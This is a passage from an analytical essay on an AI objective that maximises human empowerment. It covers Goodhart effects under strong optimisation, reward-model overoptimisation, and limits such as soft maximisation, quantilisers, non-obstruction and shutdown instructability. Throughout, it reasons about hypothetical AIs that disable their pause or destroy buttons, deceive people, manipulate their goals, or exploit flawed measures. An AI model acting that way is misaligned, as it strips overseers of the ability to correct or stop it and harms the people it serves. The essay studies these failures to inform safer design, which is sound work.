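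A lapse in practice also makes the robot less tolerant of pauses. Once the person's unaided power has fallen to 4 bits, the robot contributes 6 bits instead of 3, and the highest chance of a pause it will accept drops to 1.6 per cent. If the chance of a pause later fell from 10 per cent to 5, the robot would still keep the button disabled unless it first retrained the person. It would be partly right to do so, because a pause would by then do more harm. People who want to keep the ability to switch off such an AI would therefore have to switch it off regularly while they can still manage without it.

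### When everybody gains power

The AI might end up with far more power than people even if it never tries to. Heitzig and Potham call this "inadvertent power seeking" and give the example of a robot that does research and tells a person its findings, some of which only the robot can understand. Suppose it makes 1,000 discoveries, each of which gives whoever understands it one more yes-or-no choice, and the person understands ten. The person gains 10 bits of power and the robot gains 1,000, but the objective counts only the person's gain.

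Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem if the robot's power rises along with people's. The answer depends partly on what the robot does with the other 990 discoveries. If it uses them on the person's behalf, it contributes more and has more reason to keep running. The answer also depends on what counts as disempowering someone.

Bales distinguishes the power to do things from power over others. The first kind need not come at anyone's expense. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and can do more, but so can the patients. Power over others is the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't. Bales calls it domination when it is illegitimate, and domination always disempowers somebody. He also describes incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to build good lives for themselves, and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence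 over the course of civilisation.

Bales considers AIs that have no concern for people, and he thinks the arguments that they would take over are speculative. He finds radical disempowerment most plausible if an AI's goals extend over long periods and large scales, because such an AI might never have enough resources and might treat even minor interference as a threat. A human-empowerment objective like Cannell's is long-term and large-scale by design. But it also gives the AI a reason to care about people, so its effect on each of the three forms of disempowerment has to be considered separately.

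Maximising human empowerment offers the best protection against humans being incapacitated. An AI with this goal would lower its own score by taking people's food, land or tools, unless it gave them something that scored higher. This is an advantage over an indifferent AI, which might take the same resources simply because it had a use for them.

It is less clear whether the AI would dominate people. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The coach has power over the players but doesn't dominate them, because they consent and the coach acts for their benefit. An AI that maximises human power also acts for people's benefit, at least as it measures benefit. But players can withdraw their consent by leaving the team or asking for another coach, and people can't withdraw theirs once the AI has disabled the pause button.

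Some philosophers hold that a powerful party can dominate a person without ever interfering. The objective does not measure this kind of domination. Someone with eight open rooms has 3 bits of empowerment whether or not the AI could lock every door tomorrow, provided it never would. A binding promise to leave the doors open would help, but the AI has a reason to promise only what it would have done anyway.

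A very capable AI that maximised human power might also stay involved in people's lives for longer than an indifferent one. Bales suggests that AIs would have most reason to control people while people could still threaten them or do useful work for them. An indifferent AI that had grown far beyond that stage might leave people alone. An AI that maximised human power would still have a reason to influence anyone who was about to give up some of their power, however strong it became, because it would be trying to improve people's lives.

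### Three voters and five

To illustrate disenfranchisement, Bales imagines that people keep a flourishing Earth while AIs control the rest of the galaxy. People would live well but have no say in most of what civilisation became. An AI maximising human empowerment would have some reason to give them a say, because their choices would then affect more of the galaxy. But Heitzig and Potham measure the power of individuals, and an individual has very little influence over a decision that many people share.

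Suppose a group has to choose between two constitutions by majority vote, and the AI considers each of the other voters equally likely to favour either one. With three voters, each of them gets the constitution they want with a probability of 3/4. Counting the two constitutions as the only goals, with $\zeta=2$ and no delay, each voter's power is

$$\log_2\big(2\times(3/4)^2\big)\approx 0.17 \text{ bits}.$$

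If the AI imposes one of the constitutions, each person is certain to get one result and cannot get the other, which gives each person 0 bits of power. The AI therefore lets the three people vote. With five voters, the probability that a voter gets the result they vote for falls to 11/16 and each voter's power falls to −0.08 bits, so the AI scores higher by choosing the constitution itself. In a very large electorate, each voter's power approaches −1 bit.

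| How the group decides | Chance that a voter gets their choice | Goal-attainment power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Three people vote | 75% | 0.17 |
| Five people vote | 69% | −0.08 |
| Eight billion people vote | 50% | −1.00 |
| The AI picks one constitution | 100% or 0% | 0.00 |

The AI would abolish large elections because the measure scores certainty above chance, and the result of a large election is effectively random to any single voter. This follows from the axioms, which require $\zeta$ to be greater than 1. Channel capacity is never negative, so using it as the measure would always give voting a slightly higher score than not voting, though for eight billion people the advantage is practically zero.

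Heitzig and Potham mention a possible remedy in a footnote, which is to also measure the power of groups to reach collective goals and include it in the total. Five people who agree can bring about either constitution, so the vote is worth 1 bit to them as a group, and the AI would lose that bit from its total by deciding for them. But eight billion people can form about $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ groups, and somebody would have to choose which ones count.

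## How errors in the measure grow under strong optimisation

An AI that abolished large elections because it ranked a certain result above a chance one would have computed everything correctly. The fault would lie in its formula. An AI could also have a good formula and misjudge what its plans will do. It helps to keep such errors apart, because a more capable AI would make fewer of some and just as many of others. Suppose an AI has to choose a plan for a fishing village:

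| Source of error | Example | If the AI becomes more capable |
|---|---|---|
| The idea that people want power | The villagers want to close their bay to fishing for ever | The error stays |
| The formula for power | Sixty kinds of bait count as sixty options and a school as one | The error stays |
| The estimate of what the formula gives | The AI samples 1,000 possible futures and misses the storm that wrecks the harbour | The error shrinks |
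| The world model | The AI expects the villagers to use an electronic market that they will never trust | The error shrinks, but less for plans unlike anything tried before |

A superhuman optimiser would use the same formula as a weaker AI, but it would compare far more plans, so it would be more likely to find the ones that the formula overrates most.

### Bait, banknotes and a sunken boat

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four types of Goodhart effect, in which a measure stops tracking its goal when it is optimised.

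Regressional Goodhart requires only an inexact measure. If an AI scores a million plans for the village and its scores are right on average, the plan with the highest score is probably good, but its score is probably too high, partly through luck. Manheim and Garrabrant say this is unavoidable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, but treats this type as the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a high score. The two views are compatible. Suppose the true benefits of plans have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A plan that scores 6, with an error of the same standard deviation, has an expected benefit of 3. A plan that scores only 4, with an error half as large, has an expected benefit of 3.2. An AI that allows for luck would choose the second plan, provided it knows how large its errors are.

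In extremal Goodhart, the AI pushes the measure into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. People in villages with well-stocked shops usually have more power than people in villages with bare ones, partly because good shops come with roads and savings. An AI that learned this from real villages might conclude that a shop with a million kinds of bait would make people extremely powerful. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The measure may be a simplification that was accurate enough in the observed range, like a straight line fitted to a gentle curve, or the world itself may work differently beyond some point, as when a shop has more goods than anyone could look through in a lifetime. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than the regressional type, because the change can be sharp.

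Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention breaks the relationship between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a builder who puts up so many windmills that they slow the wind. Similarly, money gives a villager power because other people will work for it. If the AI printed a fortune for every villager, each would have more money but could hire no more help than before. The AI's forecasts can have a similar effect. Heitzig and Potham point out that a world model used for decisions will sometimes have to make predictions that influence what they predict. If the AI predicts that a girl will never learn to handle a boat, and therefore gives her no lessons, she won't learn, and the data will appear to confirm the prediction.

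Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with different goals. As the story goes, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. Heitzig and Potham's objective favours whoever has the least power, so a fisherman could gain by sinking his old boat, and a family might keep a grandmother helpless so that the household keeps receiving help. The adversary could also be the AI. If it learned some other goal in training, it could choose plans that serve that goal while scoring well on its designers' measure. An AI that only maximises the written formula has no such hidden goal, but it can still cause the other three effects.

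### One plan in a million

How much the error in a measure reduces an AI's gains depends on how often very large errors occur. Suppose each plan's true power and the error in its score are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). One plan in a million then scores 6.7 or more. On average, half of a plan's score comes from true power, so a plan that scores 6.7 has an expected true power of 3.4. An AI that could see true power directly would get 4.8 by selecting just as strictly. People therefore lose nearly a third of the possible gain to error, but they still benefit when the AI searches harder.

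It may not if the errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The table compares normal errors with errors that follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed example. True power is normally distributed in both cases.

| Share of plans that score as high | Score, normal errors | Expected true power | Score, heavy-tailed errors | Expected true power |
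|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 100 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 0.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 1 in a million | 6.7 | 3.4 | 103 | 0.04 |
| 1 in a billion | 8.5 | 4.2 | 1,030 | 0.004 |

A score of 103 almost always comes from one very large error, so it gives almost no information about true power. With errors like these, people would be better off with an AI that accepted any plan scoring in the top tenth than with one that accepted only plans in the top millionth.

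*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. If the error is independent of the true value and has a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than the true value's, then the expected true value approaches its average before selection as plans are selected for ever higher scores. If large errors instead become rare as fast as they do under a normal distribution, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit. The paper mainly concerns training language models on human feedback, where developers usually penalise a model for straying from its starting point. It shows that, with heavy-tailed errors, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to its starting point and being no more useful than before.

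Measuring power in bits shrinks large errors, though perhaps not enough. Suppose the AI has a 1 in $k$ chance of overstating the number of someone's options at least $k$-fold. This error in the number is heavy-tailed, but taking the logarithm turns a thousandfold overcount into an error of only about 10 bits. If true power is normally distributed across plans, with a standard deviation of 1 bit, the expected true power of the chosen plan rises with its score but levels off at 0.69 bits above the average plan. Such errors lie between the two cases that Kwa and colleagues' theorems cover.

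### When the worst plans have the largest errors

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which excessive optimisation of the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the error's distribution determines which law applies. Their proof assumes that the error is independent of the goal, which is restrictive. Majka and El-Mhamdi extend the work to errors that depend on the goal in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025).

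When the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the expected true value keeps rising with the score, even though the score becomes almost useless for ranking the very best plans. This is called the benign case.

The condition about variation matters. Suppose true power has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and the correlation between them is −0.75. The formula for the expected value then gives a loss of 0.25 points of true power for each point of score, so a plan that scores 4 should leave people 1 point worse off than an average plan. Somebody could notice this early, because the measure would be just as misleading for ordinary plans.

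The problem is harder to notice when the scores are right on average. Kwa and colleagues construct a case in which the AI misjudges only plans whose true value is within one standard deviation of the average, which are about two thirds of all plans. The mistakes cancel out at every level of true value, and none of the distributions is heavy-tailed. Yet nearly all the plans with extremely high scores are mediocre ones that the AI has overrated. (Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit of the expected true value. It appears to be 1, because the better mediocre plans need a smaller overestimate to reach a high score, but in either case selecting for still higher scores eventually stops helping.) For the village, the mediocre plans might rely on untested inventions, which are hard to assess beforehand and turn out to change little.

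Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case is worse. True power averages 1 and is never negative, and the error tends to be larger the less true power a plan provides. When the smallest possible error is 1, the expected true power of plans that score above a high threshold $m$ is roughly

$$\frac{1}{m^{\,b-1}}.$$

The number $b$ sets how quickly large errors become rare. With $b=3$, plans that score above 10 leave people with about a hundredth of the average plan's power. With $b=4$, they leave people with about a thousandth. Thinner tails (larger $b$) therefore do more harm here, because a very large error is then stronger evidence of a bad plan. The opposite happens when errors are independent.

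The encryption box described earlier shows how a measure of power could produce errors like this. Its channel capacity is high because every input has a different effect, which is also why nobody can learn to use it. But this one plan doesn't show how errors are distributed across all the plans a superhuman AI would compare.

### Reward models and their tails

The best-known measurements come from language models. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared this score with a separate one that stood in for the true goal. According to Kwa and colleagues, continued optimisation against a small reward model eventually made the answers worse in that study.

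Gao and his co-authors give answer length as an example of causal Goodhart. Longer answers may be better on average because they contain more information. If a reward model learns to favour length, optimising against it will produce longer answers that contain no more information than the short ones did. The researchers did not expect adversarial effects in their results, because their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately. They warned that their curves might not apply to systems that could, which would include any superhuman optimiser.

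Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two public reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of text fragments and 16,000 strings written by a chat model, and most of the distributions looked roughly normal. They also searched for inputs with extreme rewards. The highest-scoring one got 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, and the chat model would almost never have produced it. They could not rule out heavy tails, because there are more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings.

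Optimising against a reward model should not make answers worse if the model's errors are light-tailed and independent of the answers' true quality, yet Gao and his co-authors saw answers get worse. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent. The features that a reward model overrates may be ones that people dislike. If so, checking the tails of the errors in an estimate of human power would not be enough to show that an AI can safely maximise that estimate.

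These reward models scored text rather than estimating anyone's power. The lunar lander copilot, which hovered when its empowerment bonus was too large, is a closer example.

### The last hectare

An AI can also do harm without misjudging anything if its objective leaves out something people value. According to *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell formalised the intuition that such an omission can be catastrophic once the AI makes the best possible use of its resources. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe that work as dealing with limited resources and a partly specified goal.

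A small model shows why the last bit of optimisation can be the most harmful. Suppose the village has 100 hectares to divide between an old graveyard and a district of harbours and workshops. The district gives people power, and they care about the graveyard even though it gives them none. Suppose also that they value each use at $\log_2$ of its area, so that halving either one loses them 1 point, but the AI's score includes only the district.

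| Workshops (hectares) | Graveyard (hectares) | AI's score | Value to the villagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 5.64 | 11.29 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.49 | 9.81 |
| 99 | 1 | 6.63 | 6.63 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 6.64 | 3.32 |

A slightly less thorough AI would stop at 99 hectares of workshops and leave the last hectare alone. Going from there to 99.9 adds 0.01 to the AI's score, and the villagers lose 3.3 points. As the AI takes what remains, its score approaches 6.64 and the villagers' loss grows without limit.

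This result depends on the land being limited, on the workshops always being able to use more of it, and on the graveyard contributing nothing to anyone's power. It also assumes that nothing can compensate the villagers for losing the whole graveyard. A well would be safer than the graveyard, because people without water can't do much. An AI that maximises people's power has a reason to preserve food, health and knowledge without anyone having to list them, which is an advantage of empowerment over narrower objectives such as income or reported happiness. The danger is limited to things people value for their own sake and to errors in how the formula defines power.

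### Ten options that matter

Many of those mistakes come from counting. Suppose a person has ten options that matter to them, such as where to live and whom to marry, and 1,000 trivial ones, such as which ringtone to use. If each is a goal that they can attain with certainty, their power is $\log_2 1{,}010$, or 9.98 bits. If they lose the ten important options, they lose nearly everything they care about, but their power falls by only 0.014 bits, to 9.97. Ten new ringtones would restore it to 9.98.

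This follows from Heitzig and Potham's axiom that the labels of the goals must not matter. The axiom also implies that someone who can choose among three prison cells has as much power as someone who can choose among three houses.

Weighting the options by importance would help. If each important option counted as much as a hundred ringtones, losing all ten would lower measured empowerment by a full bit. But someone would have to decide which options are important, and the objective was meant to avoid that kind of judgement.

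Even without weights, someone has to decide which options count as different. Studying medicine could be one option, or 3,000 if the list distinguishes 20 universities, 30 specialisms and five starting years. The person can do the same things either way, but an AI using the longer list would protect access to medical school far more strongly. Heitzig and Potham write in an appendix that a separate list of goals invites both mistakes and manipulation, because some goals come in many more variations than others and some are much broader. Elsewhere they hope that designers can derive the list from what large language models have learned about typical human goals. That would remove the need for data about particular individuals, but the resulting list may well divide some activities, such as eating dinner, into more options than others, such as sitting in silence.

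The appendix offers a way to do without a separate list, which is to make every possible state of the world a goal. If states can recur, every possible sequence of future states becomes a goal instead. When each choice has a certain result, the weighted number of goals $N$ that a person can reach from state $s$ is

$$N(s)=1+\gamma_h^{\zeta}\sum_{s'}N(s').$$

The sum runs over the states $s'$ that the person can choose next, and the 1 stands for the present state. Power is $\log_2 N$. As before, $\gamma_h$ is the person's discount factor and $\zeta$ is the reliability parameter.

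Designers no longer have to list goals, but trivial choices count for more. With $\gamma_h=0.99$ and $\zeta=2$, a person who chooses once among ten careers has 3.4 bits. A person who can only switch a lamp on or off at each of ten steps has 10.7 bits, because every sequence of on and off is a separate goal. The rule thus brings back channel capacity's bias towards small, frequent changes, which goal-attainment power avoids when its list of goals is sensible.

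The result also depends on how detailed the world model is. If the model tracks the lamp but not the person's mood, switching the lamp on or off creates new goals, but cheering up does not. Heitzig and Potham list the model's level of detail, its training and the choice of goals among the things that could go wrong. A superhuman AI would probably have a very detailed model, and under this rule more detail would mean more goals that nobody has ever cared about.

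### A path that most goals share

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell argues that empowerment resists Goodhart effects because the long-run plans for most goals converge on it. If he is right, an AI that optimised harder for empowerment would stay close to what people want.

This argument gives some support to the idea behind the objective. Suppose everything people value apart from power were unrelated to their power and did not compete with it for resources. An AI that chose a plan ranking in the top one in a million for true power would then give people a great deal of power and an average amount of everything else. They would miss some possible gains but lose nothing. The well in the village would do better than average, because people's power depends on it.

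The argument fails in the case of the graveyard. Two plans can call for the same actions for a long time and diverge when resources run short, and in the model above nearly all the harm comes after that point. Cannell also describes empowerment as close to the median of all self-interested goals, but a plan close to that median can still be far from the villagers' particular goals.

The argument supports the formula even less. Someone who wants to build an observatory and someone who wants to cure a disease would both begin by getting money, tools and allies, not 1,000 ringtones. So if most goals converge on anything, they converge on a kind of power that counting options doesn't measure. Cannell could rightly reply that this shows only that counting is a bad formula, but then the protection would have to come from a better formula, which somebody still has to find.

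He accepts that some approximations of empowerment would break the convergence in ways that matter, but he thinks developers are less likely to use them, and that they would handicap a selfish AI just as much as an altruistic one. The comparison with a selfish AI is doubtful because, as explained earlier, an AI can overrate other people's power without its plans failing. Developers also might not reject a bad approximation, since they would have to choose by testing the candidates on ordinary cases, such as locked doors, where even a formula that counts ringtones gives sensible answers.

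Cannell also cites experimental evidence that the convergence is fast. Most of the experiments he surveys involve agents that maximise their own power in simple environments, where they learn to walk, use keys or escape from predators. These results support the view that power helps an agent with other tasks. They are much weaker evidence about errors in estimating someone else's power, and the environments offer few ways to exploit such errors.

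## Limiting the optimisation and judging a proposal

Designers can keep an AI from acting on plans that the measure overrates by making it less strict about choosing the highest-scoring plan, forbidding some plans regardless of their score, or changing what it plans for. Each remedy also reduces how much the AI could help people.

### One harmful plan among a thousand

Heitzig and Potham use soft maximisation, in which the AI takes an option with a score of $Q$ bits with a probability proportional to

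$$2^{\beta Q}.$$

The strength $\beta$ sets how strictly the AI maximises. At 0 it chooses at random, and at infinity it always takes the option with the highest score. A delay lowers every option's score by the same number of bits, so the odds of choosing one over another don't change. The AI is therefore as careful about people's power in the far future as about their power now.

Suppose an AI has 1,000 sound plans that score 10 bits each and one harmful plan that wrongly scores 20. It chooses the harmful plan 3 per cent of the time at an optimisation strength of 0.5, 51 per cent at 1 and 99.9 per cent at 2. At a strength of 5, which Heitzig and Potham used in their gridworld, it would choose a sound plan about once in a trillion attempts. The setting did no damage in the gridworld because there was no such harmful plan to choose.

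To keep the chance of harm below 1 per cent, the strength must be no higher than about 0.33. If a more capable AI finds five harmful plans that score 20, the limit falls to 0.1. With 11 such plans, no strength is low enough, because even a random choice would be harmful more than 1 per cent of the time. If there is only one harmful plan but it scores 30, the limit is 0.17. A more capable AI may also find more sound plans, which would raise the limit. Designers therefore can't safely keep the same strength as the AI improves, unless they know how fast the harmful plans multiply compared with the sound ones.

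Most things an AI could do are pointless rather than sound or harmful, so the last three columns of the table add a million pointless plans that score 0.

| Strength | Harmful, without useless plans | Harmful | Sound | Useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.1% | 3% | 97% |
| 1 | 51% | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% |

This AI chooses a sound plan at most a third of the time, however strongly it optimises. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly argues that weaker optimisation is an inefficient safety measure, because it restricts all of an AI's planning and execution.

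A low strength can also cause harm. Suppose that at each of 1,000 steps the AI could do something destructive, which it correctly scores 10 bits below the alternative. At a strength of 1, the probability that it does so at least once is 62 per cent. At a strength of 2, the probability is only 0.1 per cent, but at that strength the AI almost always chooses the overrated plan. The earlier example of the drowning stranger needed a strength of about five billion.

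Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that opens boxes of switches and hands a person the ones they can read. To get to the next box, it has to flip the remaining switches. Some of these switches destroy the world, and the share that do grows with each box. Because the robot maximises softly, it will sometimes flip one, so at some point it does better to stop opening boxes. A softer robot should stop earlier, but it is also more likely to open another box by mistake. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot could plan as if it maximised more softly than it does when it acts. This would make it cautious about its own mistakes, but acting less softly would make it more likely to choose a plan whose value it has overestimated.

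### Drawing from ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different limit, the quantiliser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, such as the trades human traders make, keeps the best-scoring fraction $q$, and picks one of those at random instead of searching for the most profitable trade.

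According to the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a plan $x$ with probability $P(x)$ in the base distribution has the probability

$$Q(x)=\begin{cases}P(x)/q & \text{if } x \text{ scores above the threshold,}\\ 0 & \text{if } x \text{ scores below it.}\end{cases}$$

Plans exactly at the threshold share the remaining probability in proportion to $P$. No plan can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was among ordinary plans, however high its score. With the 1,001,001 plans above, all equally likely, and a $q$ of 0.1 per cent, the AI chooses a sound plan about 99.9 per cent of the time and the harmful one about 0.1 per cent of the time. Soft maximisation never chose a sound plan more than a third of the time.

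*Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple. The paper then raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from. If the base distribution consists of plans that people have carried out, a quantiliser would hardly ever build the panel of lamp switches, because people hardly ever build one. It would also never use a cure that nobody has thought of, so most of the benefit of a superhuman AI would be lost. If the distribution instead contains everything the AI can think of, it includes harmful plans too. If one plan in 2,000 is harmful and all the harmful plans score in the top 0.1 per cent, a quantiliser with a $q$ of 0.1 per cent would choose a harmful plan half the time.

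Someone also has to choose $q$. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) includes among its open questions when an agent could adjust such a threshold by itself. The risk also adds up, so a quantiliser with a 0.1 per cent chance of harm per decision has a 63 per cent chance of causing harm at least once in 1,000 decisions.

The guarantee concerns harms that the score leaves out. According to the online post *when to use quantilization*, the original theorems assume that anything left out can only make a plan worse. But measures of human power also leave out good things, such as an evening with friends. Ordinary plans include many such evenings, while the top 0.1 per cent of plans by power might include none. It is also not unusual for a guardian to forbid a climb or refuse to release an inheritance, so a quantiliser could easily do the same. Quantilising makes strange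 plans rare, but it doesn't correct how the formula ranks familiar ones.

### Power that must not fall

Heitzig and Potham also consider using power as a limit on an AI that has some other task. The AI would assist whoever is currently in charge of it, learning from that person what they want, but only through actions that keep people's combined power from declining in the long run. An action is permissible if

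$$\mathbb{E}\big[2^{-L(s')}\big]\le\frac{2^{-\eta P(s)}}{1-\gamma_r}.$$

The left side is the discounted total of penalties that the AI expects after the action. The right side is what that total would be if combined power stayed at today's level $P(s)$ forever. The number $\eta$ (eta) sets how strongly the AI dislikes inequality between periods, and $\gamma_r$ is the AI's discount factor.

This rule would make the AI much less opposed to spending. Take one person whose power is $\log_2$ of their wealth, with a discount factor of 0.99 and the other parameters at 1. If their wealth never grows, the rule forbids them to spend any of it on something with no lasting use. If it grows by 10 per cent per period whatever they do, they may spend up to nine tenths of it at once, because growth makes up for the loss. An AI that maximised the same score would still prefer them to spend nothing. The rule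 would therefore let people build the cathedral once their wealth was growing anyway.

If the rule counts only one person and that person wants to die, the rule doesn't help them, because no later growth restores their power. In a large population the opposite problem arises. If eight billion people have 3 bits of power each, a gain of about a billionth of a bit for everyone else makes up for one death, so the rule would let an AI sacrifice a person for its task. Designers could apply the rule to each person separately, but then it might forbid everything, because almost any decision slightly reduces somebody's power. Heitzig and Potham note that constraints of this kind can be impossible to satisfy. For example, when a storm is about to wreck the harbour, every available action may lead to a decline in power.

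The constraint also inherits the formula's errors. Suppose the AI's task takes ten important options away from people, and the AI can restore the score by adding ten ringtones. The AI has no reason to add them as long as people have more power than the constraint requires. Once they don't, it will look for the easiest way to make up the difference, which may well be the one the formula overrates most.

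### One goal at a time

Turner's idea of non-obstruction avoids this kind of substitution. An AI is non-obstructive if switching it on leaves people no worse off for any goal in a chosen set:

$$V_g(\text{AI on})\ge V_g(\text{AI off})\quad\text{for every goal } g \text{ in the set.}$$

Here $V_g$ is how well people would do if they had goal $g$ and pursued it in their own way. Suppose a person can attain each of ten goals 90 per cent of the time without the AI. The AI could make nine of them certain and the tenth impossible. Goal-attainment power would rise from 3.02 to 3.17 bits, even though the AI would be obstructing the tenth goal.

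Of the remedies, non-obstruction best handles the cases in which people want to give up power. The villagers could close their bay to fishing without the AI, so the AI may not stop them. The same holds for somebody who wants to spend their savings or go through the one-way door, or who has decided to die.

The non-obstruction condition also protects burglars, unless the designers leave burglary out of the set of goals. When two people want the same plot of land, helping either of them may obstruct the other. The condition also gives the AI no reason to help anyone, since even a rock satisfies it.

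The comparison with an AI that is off is also a problem if people would otherwise switch on a worse AI, because nearly anything the first one does then counts as an improvement. Limiting the comparison to what people could do by themselves over the next month or so would help, but it would miss slower damage.

Another approach defines control through the off switch. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines shutdown instructability, a form of corrigibility, and proves that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user. The paper also analyses non-obstruction. An AI with shutdown instructability must remain open to shutdown even when it calculates that disabling the off switch would be better.

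### Two horizons

A shorter horizon makes the AI less willing to accept losses now for gains later. The helper that built tools while a person waited behind locked doors would make the person wait up to 68 periods at a discount factor of 0.99, but only up to six at 0.9. At 0, it would never make anyone wait and would always leave its pause button working.

In the corridor experiment, the helper blocked the passage because of its short look-ahead. That look-ahead limited which options counted, not how far ahead the helper planned. Designers can make an AI plan less far ahead and still have it count people's long-term goals. An AI that considered only people's power today, but counted goals that take them fifteen years to reach, would still keep schools open. However, it would see no value in building a school that only the next generation could use.

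*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* favours short horizons over weaker optimisation, because short horizons need not reduce performance on short tasks. In the training method it describes, developers never adjust the AI based on results that come after a set time, so the AI gets no reward for elaborate long-term schemes. It reports that Farquhar and colleagues (2025) prevented language models from multi-step cheating by combining short-sighted training with approval from an overseer. For an AI that maximises human empowerment, the overseer would have to approve the school, which means judging a plan by more than the power it gives people today.

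### Learning and unlearning what people want

Cannell's mixture keeps learned short-term values separate from long-term empowerment. Heitzig and Potham suggest a mixture in which the AI starts with equal weights on all possible goals and updates those weights as it watches people. Designers can set how fast it learns and how fast it unlearns, and so choose any point between an AI that only empowers people and one that only assists them.

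Suppose a helper can either make the kitchen door work perfectly or repair the locks on all eight rooms, each of which then works nine times in ten. With a reliability parameter of 2, the helper gives up the other seven rooms once the kitchen has more than 81 per cent of the weight. Frequent trips to the kitchen might raise its weight to 95 per cent. If that weight then moves a tenth of the way back towards an equal share each day, it falls to 79 per cent after two days without new evidence, and the helper repairs all the locks. Slower unlearning would serve a person with fixed habits better, but it would leave someone who had changed their mind locked out for longer.

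Learning also removes the protection that fixed weights gave against the AI changing people's goals. If the weights follow what people want, and the AI foresees this, it can raise its score by persuading people to want things that are easy to get. To reduce deception, which is a different kind of manipulation, Heitzig and Potham propose lowering the AI's score when people's beliefs about one another differ from its own model of how people behave. The lie about the vengeful neighbours would then lower the AI's score, and the AI would have a reason to tell people what it expects. But it could also avoid the penalty by making the neighbours vengeful.

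### Planning to break down

To keep people from depending on the AI too much, Heitzig and Potham propose in an appendix to put a second model around its learned world model. In this outer model, the AI has some probability of failing in each period, after which it does nothing. The AI has to plan for such failures even if it would otherwise consider itself perfectly reliable.

In the earlier example of a person with 10 bits of power, staying in practice reduces their power by half a bit while the AI runs, but leaves them with 7 bits instead of 4 if it breaks down. If breakdowns are permanent and the discount factor is 0.99, the AI keeps them in practice if it thinks its chance of breaking down is above about one in 13,000 per period. Heitzig and Potham suggest having the AI assume a rate higher than $1-\gamma_r$, which here would be more than one in 100. The person loses the half bit in every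 period the AI runs, even if it never fails. An AI that expects to last fewer than 100 periods will also be reluctant to start projects that only it can finish.

Another proposed safeguard is to include in the outer model a small chance that the AI turns permanently into one that minimises human power. This gives the AI a reason to limit what a corrupted version could do and to let people stop it. Suppose people have 10 bits of power with a sound AI, 7 with no AI and 0 with a corrupted one, and a working destroy button lets them remove a corrupted AI at once. If the chance of corruption is above about one in 14,000 per period, the AI leaves the button working however often people press it by mistake. Without the risk of corruption, it would disable the button if the chance of people pressing it were above one in 3,000. The calculation is optimistic, because a corrupted superhuman AI might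 disable the button before anyone could press it.

The rule in the appendix appears to make this hedge far too weak. It reverses the sign of the long-term score when the AI becomes corrupted, but that score depends on the length of the future as well as people's power. With a discount factor of 0.99 and constant power, a corrupted future carries only a ten-thousandth of the penalty it should. At that weight, the AI in the example would no longer have a reason to do whatever it takes to keep the button working. Adding up the ordinary penalties for the corrupted periods would avoid the problem.

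### Worlds small enough to solve

Anyone judging a proposal should first ask for the complete formula, with a number for every parameter. They also need to know which outcomes count as different and who decided this. If dividing one option into ten changes the AI's plans, the list of options matters as much as the formula. They should also ask whom the formula counts, whether it still counts them after they die, and how the AI expects people to behave. If the proposal includes a limit, its designers should say what the AI can do when no action satisfies the limit.

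The next step is to calculate what the AI would do in very small worlds. Heitzig and Potham point out that one can solve small worlds without loops exactly by working backwards from the final states. With loops, even a world with two states can have more than one solution. In one of their examples, the equations have three, in which a person makes the better choice 52, 59 or 72 per cent of the time. Someone who expects less from the better choice makes it less often, which in turn makes it worth less. Two programs with the same formula could therefore calculate different values for this person's power. Adding a clock and a last step removes the loops. Heitzig and Potham show that the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, about 460 more steps reduce their bound on the error to a hundredth of its previous value.

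Most of these small worlds have appeared in earlier examples:

| World | Change to try | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Eight rooms, seven of them locked | Let the AI build a panel of lamp switches | It builds the panel and leaves the doors locked |
| A one-way door to the only thing a person wants | Lengthen the AI's horizon | It blocks the door |
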